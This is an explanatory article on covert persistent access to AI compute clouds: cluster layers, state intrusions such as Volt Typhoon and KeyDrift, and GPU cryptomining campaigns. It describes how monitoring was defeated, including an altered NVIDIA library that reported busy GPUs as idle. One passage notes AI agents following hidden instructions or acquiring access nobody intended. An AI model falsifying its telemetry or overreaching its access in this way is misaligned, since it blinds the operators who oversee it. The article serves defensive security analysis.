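# Covert persistent access to AI compute infrastructure and its detection

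## What covert persistent access means and how an AI compute cloud is built

Covert persistent access is an intruder's ability to keep acting inside a computer system for weeks, months or years without its operators knowing. An AI compute cloud is a large group of servers fitted with accelerators, which are specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A company uses these servers to train and run AI models, or rents them to customers who do. An intruder who stays hidden in such a cloud can copy valuable models, use the chips without paying, or corrupt what a training run produces. The intruder can also wait for a long time while preparing to cut the site's power and cooling.

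### The terms

Access means being able to do something in a system, such as read a file or change a setting, with or without permission. A foothold is any account, program or device through which an intruder has access. *Persistence*, an entry in the reference catalogues that the US non-profit MITRE keeps for security staff, covers ways of keeping access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Whether a foothold is persistent therefore depends on the interruption. For example, a program that exists only in a server's memory survives a password change but is lost when the server restarts, while a stolen password still works after a restart, until its owner changes it.

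Concealment is whatever keeps the operator from noticing a foothold. Some intruders install a rootkit, software that hides itself or other programs from the operating system's tools. Others install as little as possible and use the administration tools already on the network, a technique that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies call "living off the land".

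Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days across the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days, and one backdoor that spies planted on network appliances went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system now in order to disrupt it later. US agencies use the term for the activity of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying in October 2026 that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing". Such an intruder may steal nothing in the meantime, so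 defenders who watch only for data theft could miss it.

Eviction means removing all of an intruder's footholds, which is difficult because an intruder may have several. Someone with a stolen password, a second account and an altered piece of firmware (the software stored inside a hardware component) still has access after losing any two of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines most of these ideas in its glossary entry for *advanced persistent threat*. The term means a skilled and well-funded adversary who extends footholds to take information, undermine an organisation's work, or be in a position to do either in future. Such an adversary comes back repeatedly and adapts to what defenders do.

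Persistent access differs from a one-time theft because the intruder can return repeatedly. A thief who copies a model and leaves doesn't need lasting access, and investigators then have to find out what was taken. With persistent access, they also have to find out what access the intruder still has. The two can overlap, since a leading model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) run to terabytes and are hard to copy out unnoticed, so a careful thief may want to keep access for a long time.

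A backdoor the operator knows about is persistent but not covert. For example, the maker of a cooling system may keep a remote connection for maintenance, which the operator can log, limit or close. The connection becomes covert access when somebody else finds and uses it, or when the maker uses it for something other than maintenance. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises operators to review vendor connections that bypass the operators' own controls.

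Covert access is hardest to define for tenants, the customers who rent part of a shared cloud. A tenant may lawfully run private programs on the provider's machines for a year, even if the provider doesn't know what they compute, because the provider has permitted this use within agreed limits. WilmerHale tells operators to watch for companies under export restrictions that rent chips through a front. Such a company has broken the rules on who may rent, but it has not broken into anything, whereas a tenant who leaves altered firmware on a server before the next customer gets it has broken in.

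### The layers of an AI cloud

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone checks users' identities and receives their requests. The management zone configures the machines and collects the logs. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the training data and the models.

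The zones sit side by side, and each contains a stack of layers, with accounts and scheduling software at the top and electricity at the bottom. A lower layer can usually change what runs above it, but software in a higher layer has trouble checking the layers below. What ends a foothold depends mostly on where it is stored.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it can command | Which routine event removes a foothold |
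|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and control plane (the systems that create and configure everything else) | The cloud provider; tenants manage their own accounts | Creating, changing and deleting machines, networks and accounts | A password change ends the use of a stolen password. An added account, key or role survives it, and survives restarts, reinstalls and hardware swaps on the servers |
| Orchestration software, such as Slurm or Kubernetes | The provider, or a tenant with a cluster of its own | Which jobs start on which machines, and with what permissions | Usually none. A reinstalled or replaced server takes its jobs from the same orchestrator when it rejoins |
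| Host operating system | The provider, or a tenant who rents a whole physical server | Every ordinary program on one server, and the drivers for its accelerators | A restart clears a program held only in memory. A reinstall from a clean copy clears one stored in the system's files |
| Server firmware and baseboard management controller (BMC) | The provider, with code from the hardware makers | Power, start-up, low-level settings and firmware updates | A swap of the motherboard. A restart, a reinstall or a new disk does not reach firmware stored on the board |
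| Accelerators and network adapters | The provider; tenants supply the work | Calculations, accelerator memory and traffic between servers | A swap of the card. A reinstall of the host leaves the card's own firmware alone |
| Facility power and cooling | The facility operator and its contractors | Electricity, coolant, fire suppression, doors | Nothing done to the servers. Staff have to reload or replace the affected controller |

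The firmware row is based on Guo and Tomlinson, who write that firmware footholds survive operating system reinstalls and can survive disk replacement. For accounts and orchestration, MITRE lists added cloud credentials, cloud roles and cluster roles as ways to keep access. The rest of the table follows from where each layer stores its programs and settings. A real foothold may span several rows.

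The BMC is a small, separate computer on the server board that lets administrators manage the server even when it is switched off. It works independently of the host operating system and can restart the machine, change how it starts and install new firmware. It also reports temperature, power draw and fan speed, so some of the readings an operator would use to judge the server's health pass through the BMC.

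A host server controls the accelerators installed in it. *Confidential computing* is a hardware method that keeps data encrypted even from the server's owner, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) analyses NVIDIA's version for GPUs. The paper's threat model assumes that an adversary who controls the host can update GPU firmware and move GPUs between protected virtual machines. The method protects the secrecy and integrity of the data but not availability, so whoever controls the host can still stop the work at will.

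NVIDIA's published blueprints give an idea of how few machines control a cluster. The full-size cluster in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* has 576 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,608 GPUs in all, and four networks. One carries traffic between GPUs, one leads to storage, and one serves users and everyday management. The fourth, the out-of-band network, connects the BMCs, switches, storage equipment and rack power distribution units. Ordinary users have no reason to reach it. In this design, it shares physical switches with the network for users and everyday management, and the switches' settings keep the two apart.

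A second blueprint, NVIDIA's *Management Servers*, covers clusters of the newer Rubin systems and calls for ten control-plane servers. Five of them, for the cluster manager and the administrators' services, connect to both management networks. The other five, where users log in and submit work, connect to the everyday network and to storage. All ten look like ordinary servers, but an intruder's network access would depend heavily on which group the compromised server belonged to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes this concentration of access by calling the management plane a "blast radius multiplier".

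Everything down to the accelerators is information technology (IT), which stores and processes data. The bottom row is operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. IT failures lose people data or time, while OT failures stop equipment such as pumps. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* points out that tampering with the cooling controls could overheat GPU clusters, a risk the facility operator cannot pass to tenants through the lease. OT also has its own kinds of footholds. MITRE's definition of persistence for industrial systems includes replaced firmware and project files, which are the programs that engineers load into controllers.

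The facility's operational technology (OT) and its IT systems are supposed to be separate, but they connect in places, such as the rack power units on NVIDIA's out-of-band network and vendors' remote connections. Responsibility is also split, with Guo and Tomlinson leaving the facility's OT to a separate NIST effort. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says that people aren't thinking about this layer and that compromising it could shut down all the computers above it.

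### How AI clouds differ from ordinary data centres

The servers in a training cluster have to work together as one machine, while those in an ordinary data centre work independently on unrelated tasks. During a training run, thousands of accelerators exchange results continually, so one failed server can halt weeks of work.

This produces enormous traffic inside the building. NVIDIA's cluster blueprint specifies more than 80 gigabytes per second between each server and storage. That rate would transfer a terabyte, roughly the size of a leading model's weights, in about 13 seconds. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from corporate networks may not be feasible at such speeds, and that the accelerator networks lack points where anyone could inspect traffic. Pausing a cluster to investigate a suspicion also wastes expensive computing time, which gives operators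 a reason to wait.

The machines are nearly identical, so a flaw or a corrupted software image on one server is probably on hundreds. The similarity also helps detection, because a server that behaves differently from its neighbours should stand out, and a single known-good state (a trusted record of software, firmware and settings) can serve for all of them. Odd readings usually come from ordinary faults, though, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures every day and sometimes every hour, along with defective chips that return wrong results without any error message.

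Tenant turnover matters in rental clouds, but much less at a site where one company trains its own models. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, which covers a risk ranking by the firm Lava Labs, notes that GPU servers pass from one unrelated customer to the next. Anything the last customer left in firmware or in uncleared GPU memory then puts the next one at risk. Providers may also split a single accelerator between customers.

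Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimate that the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 751 megawatts and runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. They estimate that the OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws 295 megawatts. A rack of accelerators uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. With that much heat in one place, anyone who controls the cooling also controls whether the processors can run.

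### Who would want such access

States have the widest range of motives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names China and Russia as likely adversaries who may want to steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems that armies, industries and infrastructure rely on. A third motive is pre-positioning, which means gaining access early to keep the option of disrupting systems later, and all three motives give states a reason to be patient.

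Criminals want money, usually quickly. One group often breaks in and hands the access to another, which then locks or steals the data. According to Kutscher, the median time for that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In an AI cloud, however, criminals have a reason to stay, because they can keep making money from stolen computing time until someone notices.

Insiders already have accounts and badges. They may want money or revenge, or work for a foreign government. North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, fit both categories, and the median dwell time Mandiant reported for them was also 122 days. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, inside or outside the organisation, as the biggest security risk.

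Suppliers are often a route for third-party attackers. A company that makes cables, cooling gear or software may have no hostile aim and still deliver a component that someone else has altered. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious package into the software that accompanies PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. The buyer installs this kind of foothold itself, before there is any intrusion to detect.

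AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks by itself, are the newest kind of actor. Guo and Tomlinson count them among the insiders because they act autonomously with real permissions. An agent may be carrying out an attacker's orders, following instructions that someone hid in the material it reads, or acquiring access nobody intended while pursuing a task its owner set.

### What each kind of evidence can show

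Incident reports come closest to direct observation. They establish that an intruder had a foothold in a particular network, and sometimes for how long. But they cover only intrusions that somebody found and chose to disclose. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, and most AI companies had no duty to report breaches when the IAPS study appeared. The statistics also depend on which cases are investigated each year. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in its median dwell time from 11 to 14 days to the number of long-hidden intrusions among its 2025 cases. Old evidence is also lost, so an organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days cannot reconstruct how an intruder got in 400 days ago.

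Internet scans count machines that respond to connections from the public internet. They can show that thousands of systems are open to outsiders on a given day, but not whether any outsider gained access. They also cannot reach the private management networks where the most powerful controls are.

A laboratory demonstration proves that a mechanism works on a particular device under particular conditions, but it is not evidence that anyone has used the mechanism against a working cloud. A lack of published flaws is also weak evidence that a component is secure, because outside researchers have trouble studying proprietary AI hardware and few people may have examined the component.

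A simulation's results are only as reliable as its assumptions. The Maryland and Sandia model, which also maps how one country could degrade another's AI capacity, is qualitative and uses some assumed values, including a ten percent gap between a site's nominal computing power and what it delivers.

Expert assessments can draw on material that no outsider sees, which makes them valuable but hard to check. When US agencies state with "high confidence" that a group is pre-positioning, they give only part of the reason for that confidence. The IAPS study relies on input from 21 specialists, and the Lava Labs ranking orders risks by judged severity. Both are informed opinion about what could happen, and neither measures how often it has happened.

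## Case reports of long-hidden access to power, telecom and other critical networks

The best-documented cases of long-hidden access by a state come from utilities, telecommunications companies and government networks in the United States. Most involve Volt Typhoon, which US agencies first described publicly in May 2023.

### The 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon

The main official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which CISA issued in February 2024 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners. The US agencies confirmed through their own investigations at the victims that Volt Typhoon had broken into the IT networks of several communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. At some of these organisations, investigators found signs that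 the group had kept its access for at least five years.

Those footholds were mostly stolen passwords. The group usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, and then copied the network's central database of user accounts. Because passwords change, it came back for new copies, but it did very little in between. At one victim, it probably took the database from three servers over four years.

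Most of this access was to office networks, but in one confirmed case the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA and its partners warned that such access could let the group tamper with the heating and cooling of server rooms, among other things.

Two press accounts give more detail on electric utilities, both relying on Dragos, a US firm that protects industrial equipment and tracks a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps closely with Volt Typhoon. At LELWD, a small public utility in Massachusetts, the intruders stayed for about 300 days. Dragos told SecurityWeek that they were seeking operating procedures for the utility's operational technology (OT) and data on the physical layout of the grid. In Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*, Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, describes a midsize utility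 where Voltzite hid for "well over 300 days". The group never got beyond the office network, though it was plainly trying to reach the network that ran the power equipment. The two articles may describe the same intrusion.

### Why these methods leave little to detect

Volt Typhoon lived off the land, meaning it used administration tools already on its victims' systems and rarely installed malicious files. Much security software works by recognising such files, so it had little to detect. Staff run the same tools every day, so an alarm on every use would be useless. To spot the intruder, a defender has to know that a particular administrator had no reason to run that tool on that server.

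Stolen accounts cause a similar problem, since a login with the right password looks like any other login. An unusual login time might reveal the intrusion, but CISA and its partners think the group sometimes avoided using stolen passwords outside normal working hours. It also deleted selected log entries, removing some of the evidence an investigator would later look for.

Penetration tests, which are break-ins authorised by the owner, suggest that many industrial operators would miss such an intruder. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the firm's annual review, testers abused built-in tools without setting off an alert in 56 percent of these tests. Only 46 percent of the firm's assessments found adequate monitoring of OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring and its clients are not a random sample, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

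Defenders can still block the addresses from which intruders connect. They share lists of suspicious addresses, but this works only if attackers reuse them. Volt Typhoon routed its connections through other people's hacked devices and later changed constantly which devices it used.

### The Silent Train relays

Volt Typhoon's earlier relay system was the KV-botnet, a network of hacked routers and firewalls in homes and small offices. The US telecommunications company Lumen (2023) traced it back to early 2022 and published its findings in December 2023. The FBI disrupted the botnet that winter. One part, the JDY cluster, scanned the internet for potential targets and did not carry stolen data. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that JDY fell silent for about fifteen days after the exposure and then changed its behaviour. By June 2026 it had grown to more than 1,500 devices, according to The Executive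 Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*, a secondhand account of Lumen's research.

By then the group had a replacement for the part that the FBI broke up. Lumen's *Silent Train* (28 October 2026) describes a relay system that the company's security team, Black Lotus Labs, first saw in November 2023, shortly before the first action against the botnet. A session starts at a rented server outside the United States, passes through hacked devices in other countries, and leaves through a hacked device inside the United States. The victim therefore sees a connection from what looks like an American home or business. Up to six devices separate the operator from the victim.

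In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), lead researcher Michael Horka said the group could build a new chain of relays in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, after which the operators removed their tools from the relays. Each session usually targeted one to five victims. Some relays lasted longer. From early 2025, the group kept hacked business equipment in service for one to three months, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*.

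An intruder can keep access for five years through four-hour sessions because the relay chain is only the route in. The stolen password or altered program at the victim's end remains, and the intruder can use it again a month later through entirely different devices. Seizing the relays therefore doesn't end the intruder's access. Horka also told Kapko that Silent Train is hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

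Lumen could see the chains because it carries a large share of internet traffic. An intruder can erase the logs on a hacked router, but not a carrier's record of what passed between two routers. The group also had habits, such as reserving particular types of device for particular positions in the chain. In *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026), Horka describes a long search that eventually found a repeatable traffic pattern, which the team could then use to recognise new sessions.

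Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications and satellite companies, defence contractors, government bodies, universities with military ties, IT firms, and operators in water, energy and transport. The notifications prompted investigations that uncovered at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth (zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix). Horka warned Kapko against reading the findings as "a complete census", because a team that recognises one pattern misses whatever doesn't fit it.

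### KeyDrift and the reach of management systems

All the zero-days were in systems for managing other machines. An intruder on an ordinary server has to find out what else is on the network, steal an administrator's password and move from machine to machine, and each step may trigger an alarm. A management system already has a list of the machines, a trusted connection to each one and permission to change them. Whoever controls it can skip most of those steps, and their commands look like routine maintenance.

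Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* lists targets including Versa Director, which service providers use to run their customers' networks, and N-able N-central, which IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. A break-in at one such contractor can expose all of its clients. Investigators found that the intruders had used the products' own features for controlling computers and transferring files, and in several cases had erased or altered the logs.

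Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026), published on the same day as Lumen's report, examines one of these intrusions more closely. KeyDrift is malware found on controllers for Cisco's SD-WAN, a product that links an organisation's offices and data centres from one central point. An altered start-up service launched KeyDrift, which ran in memory inside one of the controller's legitimate programs and could read the controller's messages after decryption. It collected the keys that protect traffic between sites, for a list of devices the attackers had chosen in advance. The known targets were in satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research.

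The intruders got in through a flaw that let them bypass the controller's login. Cisco announced the flaw in February 2026, after a report from Australia's cyber security agency. Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) quotes Cisco's researchers as finding evidence of attacks going back to 2023. At least one group had therefore been able to enter these controllers for up to three years before customers knew about the flaw.

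KeyDrift's authorship is less certain. Cisco Talos calls the group UAT-11473 and has high confidence that its infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train. In February, Talos had attributed attacks through this flaw to a group it labelled UAT-8616. The shared relays suggest that UAT-11473 and Volt Typhoon are the same people but don't prove it, because Chinese state hackers sometimes share infrastructure. Several groups used the KV-botnet, and Lumen has described a supplier of ready-made relay networks to Chinese espionage operators.

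### Voltzite inside the control loop

A control loop keeps a physical process steady. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, and a valve, pump or switch makes the correction. Someone who understands a particular loop knows which readings would make the equipment shut itself down and which alarms the staff would see first.

Dragos (2026) reported in February that Voltzite had been collecting this kind of knowledge during 2025. The group broke into cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile network, and used them to reach the operations of US pipelines. It then moved to engineering workstations, which engineers use to program the controllers, where it extracted configuration files and alarm data and investigated what conditions would stop the process. Dragos therefore moved Voltzite to the second stage of a standard scale for industrial attacks,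 at which intruders can develop and test an attack on a specific system. In its announcement, Dragos did not mention any attempt by Voltzite to stop a pipeline.

Another group, which Dragos calls Sylvanite, breaks into organisations and passes the access to Voltzite. Dragos observed Sylvanite while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes a break-in at one US utility in May 2025, in which the attackers stole login details and used them to move around the network. Responders could not tell whether anyone had gone on towards the OT because the neighbouring networks had kept too few records.

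### From the choice of targets to the intent

Lee told reporters, in comments reposted by SoylentNews, that nothing Voltzite took was useful as intellectual property and that all of it was useful only for disrupting or destroying the sites. He said the group was there "for the purpose of taking it down".

US agencies had reached a similar view two years earlier, mainly from Volt Typhoon's choice of victims and its behaviour. A water company has few secrets worth years of effort, and the group mostly took passwords and then stayed inactive. CISA and its partners judged this inconsistent with traditional espionage. Lee made the same point in Fortune (2024), calling telecommunications and electric power "very strategic targets" that nobody would attack at random.

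Lee's argument is weakest where it moves from "not commercially useful" to "useful only for disruption", because states spy on more than companies' secrets. A military planner might want to know which substation supplies a naval base without planning to switch it off. Horka, who saw more kinds of victim than Dragos did, told Zetter (2026) in *Silent Train* that the group had also taken documents about military operations. He thinks the group is both spying and pre-positioning. KeyDrift's targets also suggest spying, since shutting down a policy research institute would achieve very little. Even Dragos once used the word "espionage", in the title of its *VOLTZITE Threat Group's Under the Radar Cyber Espionage on U.S. Critical Systems*.

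Dragos's client base also makes it harder to infer what intruders wanted. Its clients run power stations, pipelines and factories, where an intruder will mostly find engineering data, whatever they came for. Other victims, such as IT contractors and small suppliers, may have been breached as a way to reach someone else, so a break-in at one of them is weak evidence of any particular aim.

A long stay also does not show whether intruders intend espionage or sabotage, since patience is useful for both. Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, was also patient. It got deep into the networks of US telecommunications companies, and Cisco Talos says it used that access to collect information. Its victims included Lumen, which said it had ejected the intruders, according to Security Affairs.

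The interest in shutdown conditions is much harder to explain as spying. A spy could use this information to judge how fragile an opponent's fuel supply is, for example, but it is exactly what a saboteur needs. The case that intruders were preparing to disrupt operations is therefore strong at the pipelines, reasonable at the utilities where they pushed towards the power equipment, and weak at the satellite companies and research institutes. Even at the pipelines, preparation doesn't show that anyone had decided to attack. The agencies wrote of disruption "in the event of a major crisis or conflict", which describes an option that China may never use. Lee's wording goes further. The group that Dragos calls Electrum did attack energy sites in Poland in December 2025, but none of the accounts of Volt Typhoon described here includes an outage that it caused.

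China rejects the accusation. In April 2024 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Volt Typhoon had no connection to the government and was part of a criminal ransomware group, which locks victims' data and demands payment. That explanation fits the evidence poorly, because ransomware groups have to contact their victims to get paid, and this group stayed silent for years. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) notes that none of the reports it reviewed included a Chinese government response to the October 2026 findings.

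### How close the cases come to AI clouds

None of these reports on Volt Typhoon, Voltzite, Silent Train or KeyDrift names an AI cloud as a victim. The nearest cases involve the US Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest computers. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that a Chinese group known as QTFY broke into the networks of three of the laboratories in September 2024. US officials described that operation as espionage, and the article mentions no computing cluster. DiMolfetta's (2026) *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* cites unnamed sources who say the Volt Typhoon activity has affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The Vanguard USA's summary of that article says only that the facilities "have been targeted", which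 could mean a failed attempt.

The security firm Rapid7, as quoted by Fixed Intel, found that the operators of a backdoor called BPFdoor appeared to be targeting the platforms that telecommunications networks run on, including Kubernetes. Many AI clusters also run on Kubernetes, but the shared software does not show that any AI cluster has been compromised.

The absence of AI clouds from public reports is weak evidence that they have not been compromised, because most of the hundreds of organisations that Lumen notified remain unnamed, and they include IT firms.

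The cases establish that these groups can stay for years inside the kinds of companies an AI cloud depends on, such as electricity suppliers, network carriers and IT contractors. They can also find unknown flaws in management software, which centralizes control of an AI cloud. To get from a contractor into a cluster, an intruder would still have to enter the cluster's own management network, and there is no public record of Volt Typhoon doing that. An intruder could attack the cluster's electricity supply without entering that network.

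## Case reports and internet scans of GPU clusters

Nearly all reports of intruders on machines that run AI work describe criminals. Most of them mine cryptocurrency, running long calculations that earn digital coins while the machines' owner pays for the chips and electricity.

### REF3364 and the falsified readings

In late October 2026, the security firm Elastic observed a group it calls REF3364 mining cryptocurrency on GPU servers whose monitoring tools showed the GPUs as idle. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) summarises Elastic's findings. Mining keeps a GPU busy, hot and drawing power around the clock, and administrators check those readings when they suspect misuse.

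The intruders altered the NVIDIA software library that supplies the monitoring tools' readings. The altered library always returned zero percent for GPU use, a random temperature between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius, and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts. A large AI accelerator at full load draws several hundred watts. The library also filtered the list of programs using the GPU. Separately, a rootkit hid selected programs, files and network connections, so an administrator who distrusted the GPU readings and searched elsewhere on the same server could still have missed the miners.

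The intruders had several ways to keep their access. They added their own login key to an account, which would survive a restart or a password change. The rootkit was in files the server loads at startup, so it came back after every restart. A separate backdoor looked up the address of its controlling server in a public record on the Ethereum blockchain. The toolkit could also open a command session or flood another machine with traffic, so the group could have done much more than mine cryptocurrency.

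Reinstalling the server from a clean copy should remove all of these footholds, because they were stored on its disk. But reinstalling alone would not secure the group's entry point, which was Ray, open-source software that divides AI work among a cluster's machines. The owner had left Ray open to the internet.

The disguise was incomplete. The intruders had submitted their first commands as Ray jobs and controlled the miners over Tor, an anonymity network. Job and network traffic records can reveal such activity even when the GPU readings look normal, provided the operator keeps them where the intruder can't alter them. The chips also kept drawing power, which a meter outside the server would have registered.

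The case therefore undermines the common assumption in monitoring that the workload data a server reports about itself is good evidence. Anyone with full administrator rights on the server can change that data. Here ordinary criminals changed it to hide mining, which is about as conspicuous as GPU misuse can be.

### VoidLink and the cost of hiding

Writing a rootkit used to require a programmer who knew the core of the operating system well. VoidLink, malware for Linux cloud servers that the security firm Check Point first described in January 2026, suggests this is changing. Check Point concluded that a single developer had produced a working version in under a week, almost entirely with AI assistance.

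Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examines the components that hide VoidLink. Elastic found their source code in a data dump that it attributes to the same Chinese-speaking developer. The code contained tutorial-style comments explaining basic concepts, which an expert would hardly need. Its version numbers and notes on successive rewrites resembled a long exchange with a chatbot. This evidence of chatbot use is circumstantial, since people also write tutorial-style comments, but it is consistent with Check Point's separate evidence about how the developer planned the project.

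Elastic counted at least four generations of the rootkit, each better hidden or more stable than the last. The week that Check Point reported covers only the time from the idea to a first working version, so the refinement may have taken longer. Elastic also says the developer tested the rootkit on real targets running several versions of Linux.

VoidLink, a tool for cloud servers in general, shows that one person with an AI assistant can now produce concealment tools that used to require specialist skill. If many criminals do the same, fewer of them will be easy to find. VoidLink is not evidence that anyone has broken into an AI cluster.

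### ShadowRay 2.0 and the cluster's own scheduler

Other attackers entered through Ray before REF3364 did. In November 2025, researchers described a campaign called ShadowRay 2.0, which had been hijacking Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency since at least September 2024. OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* traces the problem to a design decision: the interface that accepts jobs does not check who sends them, because Ray's developers intended it only for isolated, trusted networks. This may be reasonable on such a network, but if a cluster is open to the internet, anyone can submit a job, and a job can be any program.

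According to the cloud security firm Wiz, once the intruders got in, they used Ray's scheduler to send their malware to every working machine in the cluster, the same way it distributes legitimate work. Management systems gave Volt Typhoon the same advantage, and these criminals gained it without a zero-day or a stolen password.

Cleaning the machines one by one has limited effect if the intruder can still submit jobs, because the malware can return within minutes of a reinstalled server rejoining the cluster. ShadowRay's operators also searched for passwords and keys to cloud services and databases, and cleaning the cluster does not revoke those credentials.

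Criminals have hijacked GPU clusters to mine cryptocurrency for years. Virus Bulletin's *Cryptojacking on the Fly* (2022) describes how the group TeamTNT broke into poorly secured Kubernetes clusters and installed NVIDIA's ordinary drivers to mine on the GPUs. More recent groups have put more effort into keeping their access. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) covers a campaign against servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI. The malware had three ways to restore itself after a restart or after someone deleted the miner. A later version added a component that was disguised as a GPU performance monitor and downloaded the malware again every six hours.

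### Canto Incognito

Canto Incognito is the largest of the recent campaigns. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, which also traced Silent Train, disclosed it in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that the campaign had been running since April and had infected more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Lumen thinks the operator speaks Italian and is motivated by money.

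Infected servers mined cryptocurrency and searched the internet for new victims. They got the address of their controlling server from four words in a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator edited the poem 11 times, and each edit moved all the victims to a new server. Blocking one address therefore had little lasting effect, and the same is true for REF3364, which used a blockchain record in place of the poem.

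The figure of 3,400 is a running total. Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* reports that just over 800 machines were active on the busiest days. Not all the victims were AI servers, and hundreds ran a PDF converter or a tool for managing code. Most seem to have been running AI software such as Ollama, which runs models on the owner's hardware, or LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models elsewhere and needs no GPU of its own. Canto Incognito is therefore good evidence that criminals look for exposed AI software, but weaker evidence about GPU clusters.

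A gateway is worth breaking into because it usually holds the keys to its owner's accounts with AI companies. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, in which intruders collected credentials and set up lasting access and cryptocurrency mining.

Lumen discovered the campaign because the infected machines were so active. In early June, its researchers were investigating a flaw in an Ivanti gateway device when one hacked device contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning for other weak machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service. LiteLLM's developers had released a probable fix in April, before the large-scale scanning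 began in May, so updating could have protected many owners. When Lumen published its findings, three of the operator's 12 control servers were still running and the campaign was still infecting new machines.

### Lava's scans of exposed monitoring

Between March and May 2026, the security firm Lava scanned the internet four times for DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes GPU readings for an operator's monitoring system to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava found more than 2,000 servers sending these readings to anyone on the internet who requested them. The readings covered over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million and belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

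An outsider could see each GPU's exact model, unique identifier, temperature, utilization, memory use, power use and any errors. A second monitoring tool, Node Exporter, exposed details of servers and their network adapters, including firmware versions, which an attacker can use to work out which known flaws to try.

These exposures differ a good deal from the open Ray interfaces:

| What was reachable from the internet | Number found | What an outsider could do |
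|---|---|---|
| Ray, as reported by OffSeq | Over 230,500 servers | Submit jobs and so run programs, unless something else restricts access |
| DCGM Exporter, as reported by Help Net Security | Over 2,000 servers | Read GPU data; on hundreds of them, also crash the monitoring tool |
| Node Exporter with high-speed network adapters, as reported by Help Net Security | 12,096 servers | Read details of the server and its network |

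None of the numbers in the table is a count of break-ins. Reading a server's temperature does not give an attacker a foothold, because it does not let them run programs or change settings. An open Ray interface is much closer to a foothold, since submitting a single job is enough to create one, but a scan does not show whether anyone has done so. The 230,500 figure may also include decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers.

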